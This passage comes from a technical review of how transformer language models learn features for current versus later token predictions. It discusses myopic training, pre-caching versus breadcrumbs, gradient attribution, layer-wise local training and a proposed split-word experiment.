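$$y_n = z_n \sum_{k=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-k}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The sum starts at the previous number, so $\sin(10\,x_n)$ doesn't help at position $n$. A two-layer transformer can still do the task efficiently by computing this sine at each position in the first layer and adding ten of the sines in the second. A model that hasn't computed the sines in advance must compute a complicated function of ten numbers in a single layer.

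Ordinary two-layer models learned the efficient method. A linear probe recovered $\sin(10\,x_n)$ after the first layer, and it can't have computed this from the input $x_n$, because the two have almost no linear relation. With the switch on 30% of the time, the normalised loss was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic model, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

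When the switch is on only 1% of the time, a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary model still had a much lower loss, 0.096 against 1.10 for the model in which later predictions could not train earlier positions. So training on later predictions can create a first-layer feature even if those predictions rarely need it.

### The loss on ordinary text

Text gives a model many more reasons to compute something useful straight away. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens and compared four versions.

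| Version of the model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Second model, with the ordinary model supplying earlier positions | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's by 1.93. The myopic model thus gets about 94% of the benefit of context, even though no later prediction has trained its features. The second myopic model's loss is only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy at the current position. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of what small language models carry forward is breadcrumbs, which are features that help the current prediction and also turn out to be useful for later ones.

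The myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the beginning of a sequence, where it can use all its computation for the next token, but it fell behind as the context grew. Results from 64-token sequences may therefore understate the value of pre-caching, since few later positions can use a feature computed earlier.

The gap also grew with model size, from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. Wu and colleagues took Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and trained them further on the same amount of text, with and without the blocked gradients. They started from fully trained models because they had too little text to train the larger ones from scratch. The myopic versions therefore began with everything that ordinary training had already built, which may have kept the gap small.

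Wu and colleagues found that during ordinary training of Pythia 410M, the part of the gradient from each position's own prediction was consistently larger than the part from later predictions. This makes it less likely that later predictions dominate early learning, although the size of a gradient doesn't show which features it builds.

In arithmetic, later predictions benefit more from computation at earlier positions. When Wu and colleagues padded the numbers in multiplication problems with extra zeros, ordinary models did better, apparently because they used the zeros' positions for intermediate steps. Myopic models did worse, and their accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5% when the padding doubled the length of each number. The extra zeros made it harder for attention to find the right digits, and losses at later positions could not train the model to use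 the zeros' positions.

Another way to measure the conflict between current and later predictions is to give them separate vectors. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, inserted an artificial token after every ordinary one. The model makes its prediction at the artificial token, and positions more than a short distance from it can attend only to the ordinary tokens. This lowered the loss by 0.042 nats in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion.

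The artificial tokens give the model more computation as well as separation. In a control with the same extra step but no separation, the loss was about 0.02 higher than in the separated model at every model size, so the part of the gain that depends on separation did not grow. The larger total gain in larger models therefore doesn't confirm the Pythia result that pre-caching matters more in them. These comparisons also cover the whole network, so they don't show whether early layers have more of this conflict than later ones.

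### Splitting the gradient into three parts

Myopic training compares two different models. To study how a single model acquires a feature, Rofin and colleagues choose one position and one layer and divide the gradient according to whether it passes through the vector there. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ the same loss with the gradient stopped at the chosen vector $r_i$. Then

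$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \big(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

All gradients are with respect to the model's weights. Subtracting the stopped gradient leaves only the gradient that passes through $r_i$. The direct part comes from the prediction at the same position, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions. The shared part never passes through $r_i$ but still affects it, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

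The shared part is harder to interpret than the other two. If $r_i$ is the vector at one occurrence of "arian", the gradient from every other "arian" in the text counts as shared. At those positions, the feature may have developed because it helped the immediate prediction or because later predictions used it. A large shared part therefore shows only that the feature developed because of gradients from other positions.

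To connect the gradient with a particular feature, Rofin and colleagues first train a model and fit a linear probe, whose direction $w$ represents the feature. They then repeat the training run with the same starting weights and the same order of data. At each step they measure how far the feature still is from its final value, and whether each part of the gradient reduces the distance:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot r_i(\theta) - w \cdot r_i(\theta^*)\big)^2, \qquad I_c = \nabla_\theta R \cdot \nabla_\theta L_c$$

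Here $\theta$ are the current weights, $\theta^*$ the final ones, and $c$ is one of the three parts. A positive $I_c$ means a small training step based on that part alone would bring the feature closer to its final value. Summing $I_c over the run gives that part's total influence. Because the researchers trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, they tracked a separate average for each part.

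### A feature for the previous token

One artificial task requires a record of the previous token, as an induction head does. The model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then has to output the token that most often followed "A". Recording that the previous token was "A" can't help the model predict the next input token, because that token is random.

The researchers trained two-layer models with and without myopic training. In some models, they also removed weight sharing by using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest.

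| Weights | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| Same at all positions | 99% | 76% |
| Separate for reading and answering | 100% | 76% |

The figures are accuracies on the first output token. With only three possible tokens, a model can often guess correctly, so 76% is a poor score. The clearest case is the model with separate weights, which solves the task even though the immediate predictions provide no useful training signal for the weights it uses while reading. Its previous-token feature comes from the pre-cached part of the gradient. Bietti and colleagues had inferred that later predictions can produce such a feature. Here the solution also disappears when those predictions can't train the earlier positions.

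In the model that used the same weights throughout, none of the three parts clearly accounted for the previous-token feature. Rofin and colleagues suspect that this model learned a less reliable shortcut.

Weight sharing alone can also produce features at positions where they have no immediate use. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on move sequences from the board game Othello and tested which squares it represented. For squares that don't affect which next moves are legal, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, the pre-cached influence was positive, and the shared influence was larger. So when a feature doesn't help the next prediction at one position, the model may have learned it more because it is useful at other positions than because later predictions read it.

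### Syntax and story position

Rofin and colleagues then trained four-layer language models on 64-token excerpts from short children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap of 0.76 nats. This is more than six times the gap in GPT-2, though the models are much smaller and the text is simpler.

Part of the difference may come from where they stop the gradient. By their description, they stop it after the head has applied its key and value matrices, whereas Wu and colleagues stop it before. The prediction at "arian" then can't train the value matrix, which determines what the head copies from "Libert". That matrix learns only from positions attending to themselves. This version of myopic training therefore restricts more than pre-caching, and it could make the model worse at combining neighbouring tokens even when the combination helps the current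 prediction. The models also trained for only 1,000 steps, so 0.76 isn't a clean estimate of what pre-caching contributes to stories.

Most of the tested features still appeared in the myopically trained models. Probes for 20 grammatical labels, such as a word's part of speech or its role in the sentence, did about equally well on myopic and ordinary models. In the ordinary models, the direct influence on these labels was significantly larger than the pre-cached influence in every layer. This measurement doesn't depend on where myopic training stops the gradient, because it uses only gradients that pass through the chosen vector.

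Each piece of a split word had the whole word's label, so recovering the word from its pieces might help a probe predict that label, but Rofin and colleagues didn't score split words separately. A probe can also predict many labels from the current token alone. For example, "the" is almost always an article. Accuracy on such labels is weak evidence of whether the layers have combined information across tokens.

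The exception was a feature for a token's position in the original story, which the model has to infer from the content because it sees only a 64-token excerpt. In the first layer, the direct influence on this feature was larger than the pre-cached influence. In the second and third layers, the pre-cached influence was larger, and it emerged partway through training.

This network has four layers, so only the first counts as early here. In that layer, the direct signal outweighed the pre-cached signal for all 21 features. In these models, at least, later predictions had their largest effect after the first layer, on a broad property of the story.

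### Estimating the split in a finished model

Repeating a training run is too expensive for a large model. Rofin and colleagues therefore derived an estimate that needs only the finished one. They remove a feature at position $i$ and measure how much the predictions change:

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i} D_j}{D_i}$$

$D_j$ is the divergence between the model's predictions at position $j$ with and without the feature. A feature that affects only the immediate prediction has a $Q$ near zero, and one that mostly affects later predictions has a high $Q$.

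They calculated $Q$ for 14,565 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 15 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, as one might expect because the word mainly restricts what can come next. A feature for colons and punctuation scored 757, and one for class and method definitions in code scored 13,711. Features related to code or text structure were especially common among both the lowest and highest scores.

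$Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence only near the end of training. The derivation starts with a hypothetical finished model in which only this feature is wrong, and determines which losses would push the weights to restore it. It also assumes that the model fits the text perfectly and that small changes have proportional effects. The losses that maintain a feature may not be the ones that created it. Chang and Bergen's bigram weights are a possible example, because they may have changed function during training.

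A more basic limitation for early features is that the measurement was made at layer 15, past the middle of the network. It also covered only about ten tokens after the feature, so it would miss a name that becomes relevant a paragraph later. Applying the same procedure to the first few layers would show what early features do for current and later predictions in the finished model, but not how they first formed.

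To test whether high-$Q$ features contain the most information about upcoming tokens, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead. The maps relied less on high-$Q$ features than on low-$Q$ ones. The features that help most with predicting the next token also seem to contain the most information about the tokens after it, which is what Wu and colleagues meant by breadcrumbs.

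### Later positions are not later layers

All these methods block the training signal between positions, but each position's own prediction still trains its early layers through the later ones. Myopic training can therefore teach the first layer to produce something useless by itself but used by an MLP ten layers higher. If a split-word feature still forms under myopic training, it didn't require a training signal from later positions, though it may have depended on the signal passed back through later layers.

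Testing the influence of later layers requires stopping the gradient between layers instead of between positions. Each part of the network then learns from its own prediction. The methods differ in which signals can reach the first layer's output.

| Training method | Signal from later positions | Signal from later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Myopic | No | Yes, at the same position |
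| Separate blocks of several layers | Yes, through attention within the block | Only from the same block |
| One layer at a time, with a simple output | No | No |
| Ordinary training with added early predictions | Yes | Yes |

Training one layer at a time removes both signals because a later position can attend to the first layer's output only in the second layer. If several layers are trained together as a block, later positions can still train the first layer through the block's other layers.

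Adding a prediction loss at an early layer, as in the Llama model trained this way, strengthens the reward for making a readable prediction early. Gradients from later layers still train the early ones, so this experiment can't show what the early layers would learn without those gradients.

### Training early layers without the later ones

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, divided models into separately trained blocks, mainly to make it easier to spread training over several machines. Each block receives the previous block's output as a constant:

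$$h_k = F_k\big(\mathrm{sg}(h_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $F_k$ is the $k$-th block and $h_k$ is its output. A small network turns each block's output into a next-token prediction, and the loss on that prediction trains only that block. The researchers discard the small network after training.

A 12-layer model with about 125 million parameters, divided into four blocks, had a final loss 0.132 nats higher than the ordinary model's 2.771 when the temporary networks were small MLPs, and 0.078 nats higher when they also contained a transformer layer. In a 400-million-parameter model, the increases were 0.112 and 0.075 nats.

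The first block's loss nearly matched that of the whole network, and the later blocks barely improved on it. Moon and colleagues interpret this as each block learning to predict the next token on its own while doing little to prepare for the block after it. So three early layers can learn a great deal without any signal from the other nine, although the temporary network also does some processing of their output.

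The increase in loss of about 0.1 nats doesn't measure the value of preparation in the early layers alone, because the second and third blocks are also cut off from what comes after them and may each contribute to it. The result with the stronger temporary network is also difficult to interpret, because adding a transformer layer after the first block gives that block a later layer to prepare for but also adds parameters and computation.

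Changing the first block's prediction target gives a better indication of what it lacked. When Moon and colleagues trained only this block to predict the next two tokens, the gap in the larger model fell from 0.075 to 0.062, well beyond the random variation they measured. When all the temporary networks predicted two tokens, the gap rose to 0.086. An early block trained only on the next token therefore seems to lose some information that later blocks could use. *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021) described a similar problem, which it calls information collapse, in networks trained with short-term local objectives.

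*Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates* (2020) comes closest to isolating a single layer. It trained small transformers with a separate loss for each layer, and only a normalisation step and an output matrix between each layer and its loss. The best loss was 3.76 with four layers and 3.80 with six, against 3.62 for ordinary training in both cases. The first layer was trained only to produce a readable next-token prediction, yet the network's final loss was less than 0.2 nats higher.

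It is uncertain how this gap in performance changes with model size. *Interlocking Backpropagation* (2020) found that ordinary training greatly outperformed separately trained modules on language, and that the gap widened in larger models. In the newer experiments, the gap with four blocks narrowed slightly between 125 and 400 million parameters. Letting gradients pass between neighbouring modules closed much of the gap in the older study, which suggests that preparation for nearby layers is particularly valuable. These results don't show which features provide this benefit.

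### A test for split words and n-grams

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues tested features for split words or n-grams in text, and Moon and colleagues did not examine individual features. The existing experiments show how much each restriction increases the loss and trace a few grammatical features, but they don't show what happens to a neuron that responds to "Libertarian".

One could test this by training the same model in four ways. The first would be ordinary training. The second would be myopic training, in which the gradient from later predictions still trains the key and value matrices, so heads can learn what to copy, but doesn't pass through them to earlier positions. The third would add a barrier after layer 3 to keep later layers from training the first three, which would learn from a simple next-token output instead. The layers above the barrier would train together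 as usual. The fourth would combine the barrier with myopic training.

The barrier comes after the third layer because the first layer may be too early for these features. Llama 2 recovers most two-piece words in its second layer, and Pythia's first MLP can't combine tokens at all. Several random seeds and an untrained model would help separate learned features from chance. The experiment would also need to compare models both at the same loss and after the same number of steps, since a generally worse model may have weaker features of every kind.

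Activation patching could then measure how well each version recovers split words, as in Busigin and Pinter's experiments. If the direct signal is enough, a model trained myopically should still recover two-piece words. This seems likely, because recovering "advanced" improves the prediction that follows it, and the first piece is available even if it isn't trained to be useful at later positions. Words with more pieces are a harder test because the middle pieces pass information along. But the prediction at each middle piece also depends on the earlier pieces, so learning to make that prediction could provide much of the same training.

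Frequent pairs without a meaning of their own, such as "of the", are the best candidates for n-gram features that form because they help make the easiest predictions. If so, these features should appear under all four kinds of training. If they weaken only behind the barrier, later layers were helping to create them. Features for names may behave differently. The next token after "Diana, Princess of Wales" is often a comma, and predicting it doesn't require knowing who she was. Her identity is therefore a more plausible candidate for pre-caching than the spelling of a split word.

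Rofin and colleagues' attribution method could show when each signal contributes if it added up the direct and pre-cached gradients separately across all occurrences of a token before comparing them. Otherwise, most of the evidence about a common word would end up in the shared part, which doesn't distinguish the two kinds of gradient.
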